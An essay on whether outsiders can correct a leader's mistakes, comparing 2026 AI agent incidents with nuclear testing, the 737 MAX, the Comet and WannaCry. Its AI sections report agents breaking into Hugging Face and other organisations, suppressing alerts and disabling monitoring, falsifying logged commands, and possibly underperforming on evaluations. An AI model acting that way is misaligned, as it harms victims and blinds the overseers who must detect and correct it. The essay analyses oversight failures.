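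California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, 126 days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face chose not to go to court, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026). Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents, and sent mostly public information and redacted letters. OpenAI replied that it had published its findings, notified the organisations affected and cooperated with the state. No court has ruled on the claims. If they are correct, a powerful state with a legal right to the records could find out how often OpenAI had lost control, but not what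 happened each time.

### Victims who did not know

Hugging Face learned of its intruder within days. Other victims learned of theirs much later or from someone else. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian government did not learn until September of a June incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

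| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed or reported it | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | The victim and the public by 16 July |
| Four accounts on other online services, used or read during the same attack | OpenAI, reviewing its records | The public on 28 July, and the services as OpenAI notified them |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Not the Australian government | The government on 10 September, 84 days later |
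| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models, in tests going back to April | Anthropic | The public on 30 July |
| Malicious code offered to an open-source project during test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute | The project's maintainer | The maintainer, in time to reject it |

Google's Gemini has entered companies' systems too, so these failures are not peculiar to OpenAI and Anthropic.

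Hugging Face and the maintainer had much weaker technology than the leading developers, but they were well placed to notice a mistake. Hugging Face watches its systems closely. A maintainer decides which code to accept, so the malicious code could not affect the project until a person approved it. The maintainer did not need to know who sent it, or even that the sender was an AI. This kind of correction takes about the least effort of any in these cases, and it works because the code is reviewed before it can do harm.

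Outsiders have a harder time noticing a mistake when an agent does not need anyone's approval. OpenAI's agents got into the four accounts with login details that were already public, and in two of them they only read what was there. In the service's logs, that may look like an ordinary customer logging in. OpenAI found these cases by searching its own records for what its models had done, and without that search the account holders might never have known.

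The later a victim learns of a mistake, the less they can do about it. Someone who hears within a day that an intruder has copied a password can change it before anyone uses it. After 84 days, the victim can still change the password, but can't be sure what happened in the meantime and may have deleted the logs that would show it. The Australian government found out 84 days late, even though the model's developer was identifiable and wasn't trying to harm the government.

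### The incidents missing from the table

The table includes only incidents that were noticed and made public, so it probably makes outsiders look better informed than they are. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit. If there were just over 80, the public knew about a third of them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as calling the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 are incidents that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 successful attacks, and some may have harmed nobody. METR, a specialist organisation that looks for such incidents, has documented 44 across several developers, including cases in which agents faked their results. That is about half as many as OpenAI alone reported to California, though the two lists use different definitions.

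A rough calculation shows how many intrusions outsiders could miss. Suppose agents break into 100 organisations, and victims notice 20 per cent of the intrusions and the developer 40 per cent, independently of each other. Together they notice 52, and nobody notices the other 48. Only the developer knows about 32 of the 52. If it discloses a third of those, outsiders learn of about 31 intrusions, including the 20 that victims noticed. The true figure could be lower, because quiet intrusions are hard for both to notice, so victims and the developer would tend to miss the same ones.

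The average delay in any list of recent incidents is also too short, because incidents with long delays may not have come to light yet. If agents broke into a government website on 1 October 2026 and the delay were the same as for Medicare, the government would not hear of it until 24 December. In early December, people would know only about the October incidents that came to light quickly.

The September case does not show that the problem is getting smaller, and there are signs that it is growing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites two findings by OpenAI. In early October the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research that found AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.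 If agents can disable the developer's monitoring, the developer's logs become less complete, and nearly all the later discoveries in the table relied on those logs.

### Two readings of the same events

On the hopeful reading, the incidents show that mistakes can still be corrected after they happen. A smaller company, using a model that was months old, found and removed agents run by one of the strongest developers in the world. The two companies found the source within nine days of the break-in. Outside researchers then worked out what the agents were trying to do, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring and paused some of its training. Nobody lost the power to respond at any point. On this reading, money and rules could shorten the delays. Developers could search their logs every day instead of after a scandal, and governments could require them to tell victims promptly.

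The other reading is that people caught these systems because the systems were still weak and were not trying to escape human control. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test. They made many clumsy attempts, ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and discussed their plans in text that investigators could later read. A more capable agent with a reason to hide might do none of these things. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. MIRI expects the worst mistake to come without a usable warning, but it also expects people to survive many earlier failures. Both readings therefore predict an incident like July's.

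The agents already tried to hide some of their actions from the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the real one. All the falsifications they saw were small, but they show that an investigator can't simply trust a developer's logs, even when the developer hands over everything it has.

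We could distinguish between these readings by measuring how the chance of noticing an intrusion changes as agents become more capable and try harder to hide. Real incidents are a poor measure because nobody can count the ones that everybody missed. With each new model, testers could instead carry out 20 hidden break-ins at organisations that had agreed to take part but did not know when to expect them. The defenders would have only tools that anyone can get, such as the best open-weight model. Because the testers would know about all 20 break-ins, they could count how many the defenders missed.

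If defenders noticed 16 of the 20 within three days for one generation of models, then 15 and 16 for the next two, that would support the hopeful reading, because they would be keeping up even with tools that were months behind. If the numbers were 16, 9 and 2, it would seem that defenders succeeded in July because the systems were weak. How quickly defenders notice matters as much as how many they notice, since fifteen discoveries after 84 days would be worth much less than ten on the first day.

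Such a trial would need strong containment, because the incidents of 2026 began in tests. It would also measure a model's ability only if the model tried to succeed. An agent that recognised the exercise and wanted people to underestimate it could let the defenders win. Testers could reduce this problem by training the model to succeed at hidden intrusions, but that would make it a more capable intruder.

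## Whether the weak can stop a leader that does not need them: nuclear testing

Outsiders who notice a mistake in time may still be unable to make the leader stop. This is most likely when the leader is far ahead and the outsiders have almost nothing it needs, as happened with nuclear testing.

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build hydrogen bombs. Many of their tests spread fallout, radioactive dust that can drift for hundreds of miles. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, between 1946 and 1958. It also governed the islands as a United Nations trust territory, so the islanders could not close a market, refuse a licence or vote out the government running the tests.

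### The Castle Bravo test

At 6.45 a.m. on 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen device on the reef of Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), they expected it to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the lithium in the fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which the designers knew would take part in the reaction. They expected little from the rest, lithium-7, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The full explanation was still secret in 2014.

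A better estimate of the yield would not have protected the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) find in their official history, *Castle Bravo*, that the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons and told the test's scientific leaders 11 days beforehand. They also conclude that the expected yield would still have contaminated inhabited atolls, since a 7-megaton test later that spring made a cloud of similar height and width. The wind forecast was wrong by only about 10 degrees, although Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), blamed a change in the wind.

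The planners' worse error was about how fallout would behave. In Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026), the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that they expected a cloud that large to carry the debris so high that it would take weeks or months to fall. Anyone who believed Strauss would have asked for better weather forecasts, which would have done little to make the next test safer.

Debris fell on inhabited atolls within hours. The task force had aircraft, ships and radiation instruments nearby, but took more than two days to evacuate Rongelap, the Marshallese community that received the most fallout.

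| Hours after the explosion | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | American servicemen on Rongerik Atoll reported a high radiation reading. Commanders doubted it because an aircraft had found clean air, but the aircraft had not flown where they thought |
| 13 | Commanders ordered aircraft to survey the inhabited atolls. The orders stayed in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours |
| 29 | An officer sent to check the reading began to evacuate the servicemen on his own initiative |
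| 31 | A survey aircraft confirmed the danger on Rongelap, and the commander ordered an evacuation |
| 53 | The last people left Rongelap Island |
| 78 | A ship finished taking on the people of Utirik Atoll |

Fallout gives off much of its radiation early, so the delays increased the islanders' exposure. Doctors estimated that people on Rongelap Island had received about 33 times the radiation limit for the task force's own staff. Before help came, Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water, although nobody had given the islanders any instructions about fallout.

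The task force never evacuated Ailuk Atoll, although commanders expected people there to receive up to five times the dose limit for staff and two navy ships were available to collect them. Kunkle and Ristvet acknowledge that an evacuation would have been risky and disruptive, but say it would have cut the lifetime dose to a third. They count about 665 overexposed residents of the islands. That total equals the 236 islanders and 28 Americans who left plus Ailuk's official population of 401, so it seems most of the overexposed people were not evacuated.

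Fallout also landed on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. The National Security Archive puts the boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, and Kunkle and Ristvet put it about 25 miles outside, though Strauss claimed that it had gone in. Staying outside the area would not have kept anyone safe, because the Americans had drawn it to keep spies away from the tests. The crew reached Japan on 14 March with burns and hair loss. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Some American doctors blamed a blood infection caused by his treatment, but he needed that treatment because of the fallout.

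### The evidence in the ash

The AEC had told the public only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. After the *Lucky Dragon* returned, the AEC called Bravo "routine". Strauss privately suggested that the boat was a Soviet spy ship.

Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, held a radiation meter to tuna from the boat. A normal fish gives 20 or 30 counts a minute, and one of these gave 60,000. On 17 March he wrote to the AEC to ask which radioactive elements the ash contained, so that doctors would know how to treat the crew. According to Tokyo Tech Museum and Archives' *Scientist Yasushi Nishiwaki in the Nuclear Age*, he received no reply. American specialists who came to help also refused to tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash, for security reasons. The AEC wanted to hide this information because it could reveal how the bomb worked.

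The Japanese found out anyway. Kenjiro Kimura's team at the University of Tokyo began its analysis on 18 March and identified nearly 30 radioactive isotopes, or varieties of elements, within a month. The most revealing was uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons, such as those from fusion, knock a neutron out of ordinary uranium. A large amount of it therefore suggested that the bomb contained a lot of ordinary uranium close to its fusion fuel. Half of the uranium-237 decays in just under seven days, so only about a sixth was left when the team started, and almost none would have been left after two months.

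Nishiwaki gave the data to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project during the war. Rotblat worked out that an atomic explosion had set off fusion, and that neutrons from the fusion had then split a uranium casing. Splitting the uranium produced much more radioactive fallout than the bomb's advocates had claimed. Other governments could also work out how a bomb was built from what it left behind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that British scientists learned the key to designing a hydrogen bomb by studying debris from a Soviet test in 1955.

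Japan had no nuclear weapons, and the Allied occupation had restricted its atomic research until 1952. Japanese scientists could still trace the harm because the evidence, radioactive fallout, had landed on a Japanese boat.

Japanese scientists also checked the AEC's claims about the sea. Strauss said that the fallout had quickly dispersed and the only contaminated fish came from the *Lucky Dragon*. *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019) cites the historian Toshihiro Higuchi's view that the AEC lacked the data to know this and declared the sea safe for political reasons. From May to July, 22 Japanese scientists surveyed the waters between Japan and the Marshall Islands. They found strong contamination 350 miles from the test site and showed that it was building up in the food chain. *The hidden truth of the Bikini Incident* (Namba, 2008) gives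 an official Japanese estimate that up to 856 boats were exposed and 486 tons of fish had to be thrown away.

The scientists had more trouble getting their own government to act. In April the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, said that Japan had "no intention" of asking the United States to stop testing, because the tests protected Japan too. In October the government asked for smaller or more distant tests, but in December, under American pressure, it accepted a looser limit for radioactivity in fish and stopped inspecting the catch. A week later the United States agreed to pay Japan $2 million, without admitting liability.

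### From a call for a halt to a partial ban

In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a pause because they believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking the agreement. American officials now make a similar argument against pausing AI.

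The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations on 20 April. They asked the United States to stop testing near them or, if it would not, to take every precaution, teach them how to protect themselves and pay for their losses. American officials conceded that these suggestions were "eminently reasonable" but said the tests served peace and security. The United States then exploded another 53 devices in the islands.

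Protest spread beyond the places where the ash had fallen. By August 1955, 30 million people in Japan, more than a third of the population, had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Rotblat's findings alarmed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted a warning that Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death. In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and countries carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

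On 5 August 1963, nine years and five months after Bravo, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that public outcry over Bravo contributed to the treaty, and the laboratory has little reason to exaggerate the influence of critics of its own bomb. In a 1954 memorandum described by the National Security Archive, Mason Sears, an American diplomat at the United Nations, warned that another Bravo would make it hard to keep the support of close allies. So the United States needed its allies' support, even if it did not need the Marshallese.

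The US government also needed the support of its own voters. According to Distillations, that spring's tests dropped more fallout on the south-western United States than on anywhere else outside the tropics, and five times as much as on Japan. Japanese scientists had already shown what fallout could do to people and food. Once Americans learned that fallout was reaching them, opponents of testing had allies whom Washington could not ignore for long.

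The timing, however, depended more on the superpowers than on foreign protest. If protest had been enough, the tests would probably have stopped in the mid-1950s and would not have resumed in 1961. By 1963 both superpowers had tested enough to continue their work underground. An atmospheric ban would hinder them less than it would hinder a newcomer such as China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964. The two countries had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962 and wanted to show that they could reach agreements.

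The terms of the treaty reflect both influences. It banned the tests that did most of the harm abroad and left the superpowers free to do the tests they still wanted. Verification also shaped the terms. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. It seems that outsiders helped make fallout a problem the superpowers had to solve, but that the superpowers decided when and how.

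The treaty greatly reduced the harm. The average person's radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and then fell. But the arms race went on, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before. China and France did not sign the treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

France began testing nuclear weapons in French Polynesia in 1966, and some of the fallout reached Australia and New Zealand. On 9 May 1973 both countries took France to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and to order France to stop. It argued that depositing fallout on another state's territory without that state's consent violates its sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas.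 New Zealand asked for a declaration that tests causing fallout violated its rights.

France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not take part. On 22 June the Court voted eight to six in each case for an interim order telling France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the applicant's territory. France held one series of atmospheric tests that July and August and another between June and September 1974. The cloud from a test in July 1974 drifted over Tahiti, whose people were French citizens and had no state of their own to bring a case for them.

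Meanwhile, New Zealand sent frigates to the test area, the first with a cabinet minister aboard, and Australian trade unions boycotted French ships and goods. During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that the current series of tests would be the last in the atmosphere and that France would then test underground. On 20 December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. It said there was nothing left to decide because the applicants had obtained what they wanted, so it did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful.

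France stopped its atmospheric tests 16 months after the applications to the Court, much faster than the superpowers had after Bravo. But the Court may not deserve much of the credit, because France disobeyed the interim order and stopped only when it was ready to test underground. The case and the protests probably sped up the change, and the judgment made it harder for a later French government to resume atmospheric testing.

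The applicants never got a ruling on the underground tests. When France announced a new series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. France had planned up to eight explosions. It carried out six amid worldwide protest, then stopped testing for good in January 1996.

### How far AI resembles nuclear testing

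In both cases, the leader has information that the victims need and reasons to withhold it. Nishiwaki could not find out from the AEC what was in the ash, and California says it could not get full details of OpenAI's incidents. Both technologies can also harm people who cannot vote in the leader's country. Australia's government depended on an American company to tell it about the Medicare incident, much as Japanese doctors had depended on an American agency.

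Detection is much harder with AI than with atmospheric nuclear tests. Instruments can register an atmospheric explosion from thousands of miles away, and its debris contains evidence of the bomb's design, whereas an AI agent's intrusion may look like an ordinary login. This weakens the case for expecting an AI treaty like the 1963 test ban, because even that treaty exempted underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor.

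Protesters also had time because each test added only some of the fallout. An agreement in 1963 still prevented much of the harm that later tests would have done. A halt to AI training, by contrast, would leave existing models running, and a correction that took nine years, or even the 16 months of the French case, could come far too late.

In another respect, AI leaders are easier to restrain than the nuclear powers were. Governments carried out the nuclear tests, and no police force could arrest those responsible. AI developers are mostly companies, which need customers, investors and staff and must obey the courts of the country they work in. That advantage would shrink if governments took over the most advanced projects and ran them as weapons programmes, because a coalition of middle powers would then face a leader much more like the United States in 1954.

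The partial ban also suggests how an AI leader might respond to pressure. France and the superpowers satisfied many of their critics by moving the tests underground, where they could keep improving their weapons. A rule that covered only released AI models could likewise let developers continue the race inside their own data centres.

### Compensation in the Marshall Islands

Japan received its $2 million ten months after Bravo. The people of Rongelap, who had been exposed to more radiation than almost anyone else, waited until 1964 for Congress to grant them $950,000, or about $11,000 each. Japan was not powerful, but it was an ally whose public opinion mattered to Washington. Until the Marshall Islands became self-governing, the islanders had to seek compensation from the government that ruled them.

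The main settlement came in 1986, as part of the agreement under which the Marshall Islands became a sovereign state in free association with the United States. The United States paid $150 million into a fund, which the two governments expected to earn enough to pay out $270 million over 15 years. Of the $270 million, $183.75 million would go directly to the people of the four worst-affected atolls, $45.75 million would go to awards made by a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal, and the rest would pay for health care, radiation surveys and the Tribunal's running costs. In return, the Marshall Islands agreed to a full settlement of all claims, which ended lawsuits in American courts for more than $5 billion.

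The Tribunal then awarded money for illness and, in separate cases, for lost use of land, the cost of cleaning it up and the hardship of exile. In the land cases, it took earlier compensation into account.

| Claim | Awarded | Paid by the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, about 2,000 people | About $97 million | About $74 million |
| Enewetak land | Over $320 million | About $1.6 million |
| Bikini land | $563 million | About $2.3 million |
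| Utirik land | $307 million | Nothing |
| Rongelap land | Just over $1 billion | Nothing |

The Tribunal awarded more than $2.2 billion in land claims but paid less than 0.2 per cent of it. The two governments had fixed the size of the fund before anyone assessed the claims, and the United States had not promised to pay whatever the Tribunal awarded. Even if the Tribunal had spent its whole $45.75 million on land, it would have covered only about 2 per cent of those awards.

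The two sides also disagree about what the United States owes. The US government says it has provided more than $600 million for the affected communities, including clean-up, resettlement and health care, and regards the 1986 settlement as final. The Tribunal based its clean-up costs on a strict standard that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses in the United States, and a looser standard would have produced smaller awards. But the strict standard explains only part of the shortfall, since the Tribunal could not pay even the much smaller awards for illness in full.

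The settlement let the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more if new information showed that the original sum was "manifestly inadequate", and it asked in 2000. The Bush administration advised against paying, and Congress did not grant the request. The Tribunal ran out of money and stopped operating around 2010. In 2010 the US Supreme Court also turned down a Marshallese petition, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) notes. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only some of the cases went ahead, and the Court rejected those in 2016 without considering their merits.

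The islanders got further when the United States wanted something from them. In 2023, amid growing competition with China, the two governments renewed their agreement, which gives the American military exclusive access to the islands. Although Washington did not call it compensation, the new terms included $700 million for a trust fund that can help the communities affected by the tests, among others.

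## Whether dependence on customers and users makes correction easier: aircraft and software

Outsiders should find an aircraft maker's mistakes easier to correct than those in American bomb tests, because the maker needs airlines to buy its aircraft and governments to let them fly, while the tests needed no customers. But Boeing's 737 MAX and the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, both had faults that killed people before anyone corrected them. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a hacking tool from an American intelligence agency that had no customers, yet one man slowed the attack by registering a web address.

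### The fault in the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. Boeing was not far ahead of Airbus, but it knew much more about its own aircraft than any airline or regulator did. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle at which it meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

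The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is one of the fullest accounts. Written by the committee's Democratic staff, it is harsh on both Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It suggests that dependence on customers helped cause the mistake. Boeing wanted to offer airlines an aircraft that pilots of older 737s could fly without expensive simulator training. It played down MCAS and left it out of the pilots' manual. In an early simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told its customers or the FAA about this result.

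On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not record this fix. The next day, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off for the same reason, killing 157.

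### Why the first crash was not enough

The FAA knew soon after the Lion Air crash that MCAS had played a part. Within eight days it ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. It let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never changed the MAX's software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. Alarming as that total was, the forecast also implied that there was time to wait. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet flew only about 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so on that forecast the chance of a second crash in that period was roughly 1 per cent.

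The forecast assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. At the time, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS on two known flights, one of which had crashed. If half of all crews failed to react properly, the chance of a second crash before 10 March would have been about 45 per cent. Two flights are too few to establish the true rate, but they should have made the FAA doubt the assumption, on which the forecast depended.

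There were also other explanations for the crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from its airspace between 2007 and 2016. In February 2019, FAA officials were still blaming the pilots and told two leading members of the House committee that the accident was a "one-off". A draft FAA review that month found that Boeing had broken no rules in developing MCAS. Foreign governments could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, but they did not know about the forecast or the simulator test. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs before the second crash.

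### Who grounded the aircraft first

The American regulator was among the last major authorities to act.

| Date in March 2019 | Who | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines | Stopped flying its own 737 MAX aircraft |
| 11 | China | Became the first country to ground the aircraft |
| 11 | FAA | Told other countries that it had no data to justify action |
| By 12 | The EU, Australia, Britain, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman, Singapore and others | Grounded the aircraft |
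| 12, evening | FAA | Said it still had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13, 3 p.m. | FAA | Grounded the aircraft |

The regulators in Mongolia and Oman probably could not have checked Boeing's software, but they didn't need to, because every state controls its own airspace and can turn away an aircraft without showing what is wrong with it. They and the other regulators acted because they were no longer confident that the MAX was safe, while the FAA was waiting for evidence that it was unsafe.

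Grounding the aircraft after the second crash was reasonable even without any engineering analysis. Suppose that after the first crash a regulator thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a serious design fault. With such a fault, the chance of a similar crash within five months might be 10 per cent, and without one, 0.1 per cent. After the second crash, the regulator should put the chance of a design fault at about 96 per cent. Unlike a third crash, a mistaken grounding could be reversed, though it would cost money.

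These decisions were effective because Boeing depended on foreign customers. American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service, so other governments could ground about four-fifths of the fleet without the FAA. But they could not protect passengers on flights within the United States. It is also unclear how much they influenced the FAA, which said it had changed its mind because of new evidence. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two crashed aircraft had moved in similar ways. Investigators had also found a part in the Ethiopian wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to operate.

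A government that can ground an aircraft without proof of danger can also easily misuse that power by grounding a safe one. China was right about the danger of the 737 MAX, but it had reasons besides safety to ground it. It was developing an airliner to compete with the 737 and was in a trade dispute with the United States. Its airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had approved its return.

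The groundings contained the danger, but only Boeing could repair the aircraft, and that took 20 months. The delay gave people time to find other faults. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. Some electrical wires were too close together, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them in place.

Investigators established the cause of the Lion Air crash well after governments had grounded the MAX. *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, by Australia's transport safety bureau, explains that Indonesia led the investigation because the crash happened there. The final findings came out in October 2019, almost a year after the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they criticised MCAS for relying too much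 on a single sensor. If other governments had waited for these findings, the MAX could have carried passengers for another seven months.

### The Comet

The British company de Havilland took a long lead in jet travel when airlines began flying its Comet in May 1952. The Boeing 707, which became its main rival, entered service more than six years later.

A Comet broke up near Calcutta in 1953, and investigators blamed a storm. Another broke up near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954, killing all 35 people aboard. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the fleet then stopped flying while engineers modified the parts they suspected, without knowing what had failed. The Comets returned to service in late March, and another broke up near Naples on 8 April.

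Grounding the Comet after Elba did not save the passengers on the Naples flight, because the aircraft flew again before engineers had found the cause. Finding it took months of work at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how investigators searched for the wreckage off Elba with underwater television cameras. By the end of August they had recovered 70 per cent of the aircraft, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. Engineers also put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. After about 3,060 cycles, the cabin split at the corner of a window-shaped escape hatch. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes small cracks grow until the metal breaks.

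The British government then published the court's findings in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), which anyone could buy for eight shillings. According to Hansard (1955), the minister told Parliament that fatigue had caused the Elba crash, but that the court could give no definite answer about Naples because nobody could recover the wreckage. The court blamed no one for negligence. Bozovic, in *Remembering the Comet*, quotes the court's finding that de Havilland had designed the cabin to withstand more pressure than any country's rules required. The rules were inadequate, so other manufacturers could have followed them and made the same mistake.

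Research on old Comet cabins continued for years. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) published further tests in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* and drew conclusions they thought applied beyond the Comet. Boeing, Douglas and other rivals could use all this work without losing an aircraft of their own. It is hard to say how much they gained, because Boeing flew the 707 prototype in July 1954, before the inquiry reported, and its engineers had also thought about fatigue.

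De Havilland had to redesign its aircraft while its rivals caught up. The Comet 4 began flying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, only about three weeks before the 707. Boeing sold hundreds of 707s, while de Havilland sold fewer than 80 Comet 4s. According to This Day in Aviation, the company never really recovered from the disasters, though the 707 was also larger and could fly farther. De Havilland and the rest of the world got a second chance to develop safe jet travel, but de Havilland had lost its lead.

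That outcome is good for passengers but gives a leader a reason to hide what went wrong. Every rival that learned from the inquiry became a stronger competitor to De Havilland. The company could not keep the findings to itself because the British government ran the inquiry and published them.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it to build a hacking tool, EternalBlue. The NSA was the leader because it could break into computers that ordinary criminals could not, and its mistake was losing control of the tool. According to Fortune (2017), a mysterious group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it online. Criminals no longer had to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it.

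Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the publication. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, WannaCry began to spread. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the health service's hospitals and other care. Staff at 34 of them were locked out of infected computers, and the other 46 had different problems, often because they had shut systems down as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Digital Health (2018) reports an official estimate that the attack cost the service £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost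 work and £73 million in computing costs. The figure is approximate because nobody counted all the cancelled appointments, and it covers only the health service in England.

The hospitals could have protected themselves with far less skill than the NSA's, by installing Microsoft's free update or changing the settings of their firewalls, which filter traffic from the internet. The health service's digital agency had sent urgent warnings in March and April, but it could not make hospitals follow them. None of the 88 trusts it inspected before the attack had passed.

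Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed the attack without knowing it. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) is his own account.

| British time, 12 May 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 a.m. | WannaCry began to spread |
| 2.30 p.m. | Hutchins came home from lunch and saw reports from hospitals across the country. A friend sent him a copy of the program, and he noticed that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address |
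| 4 p.m. | NHS England, which oversees the health service, declared a major incident |
| 6.23 p.m. | Hutchins asked an employee to check what the address did. The employee wrongly concluded that registering it had triggered the attack |
| 6.45 p.m. | NHS England took over coordination of the response |

Hutchins then tested the program himself. It locked his files when it could not reach the address and shut down when it could. Registering the address had stopped this version from locking any more computers that could reach it. He thinks the program's makers added the check to keep it from running on researchers' test systems, which often answer requests to any address.

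Luck mattered a great deal. The makers could easily have left out the check or used an address that changed. The attack also began on a Friday, when most family doctors' practices were about to close for the weekend. But Hutchins registered the address as part of his job tracking malicious programs, and he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year. Other researchers were examining the same program, so someone else might well have registered the address a few hours later.

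He warned that registering the address stopped only this version. On 15 May, Check Point, the security company that published *WannaCry* (2017), registered another address to stop a new version. Neither registration unlocked files or repaired the flaw in Windows. In June 2017, other attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, a destructive program that had no such address and caused far more damage. Nobody could take back the leaked tool, so people could only update the computers it might attack.

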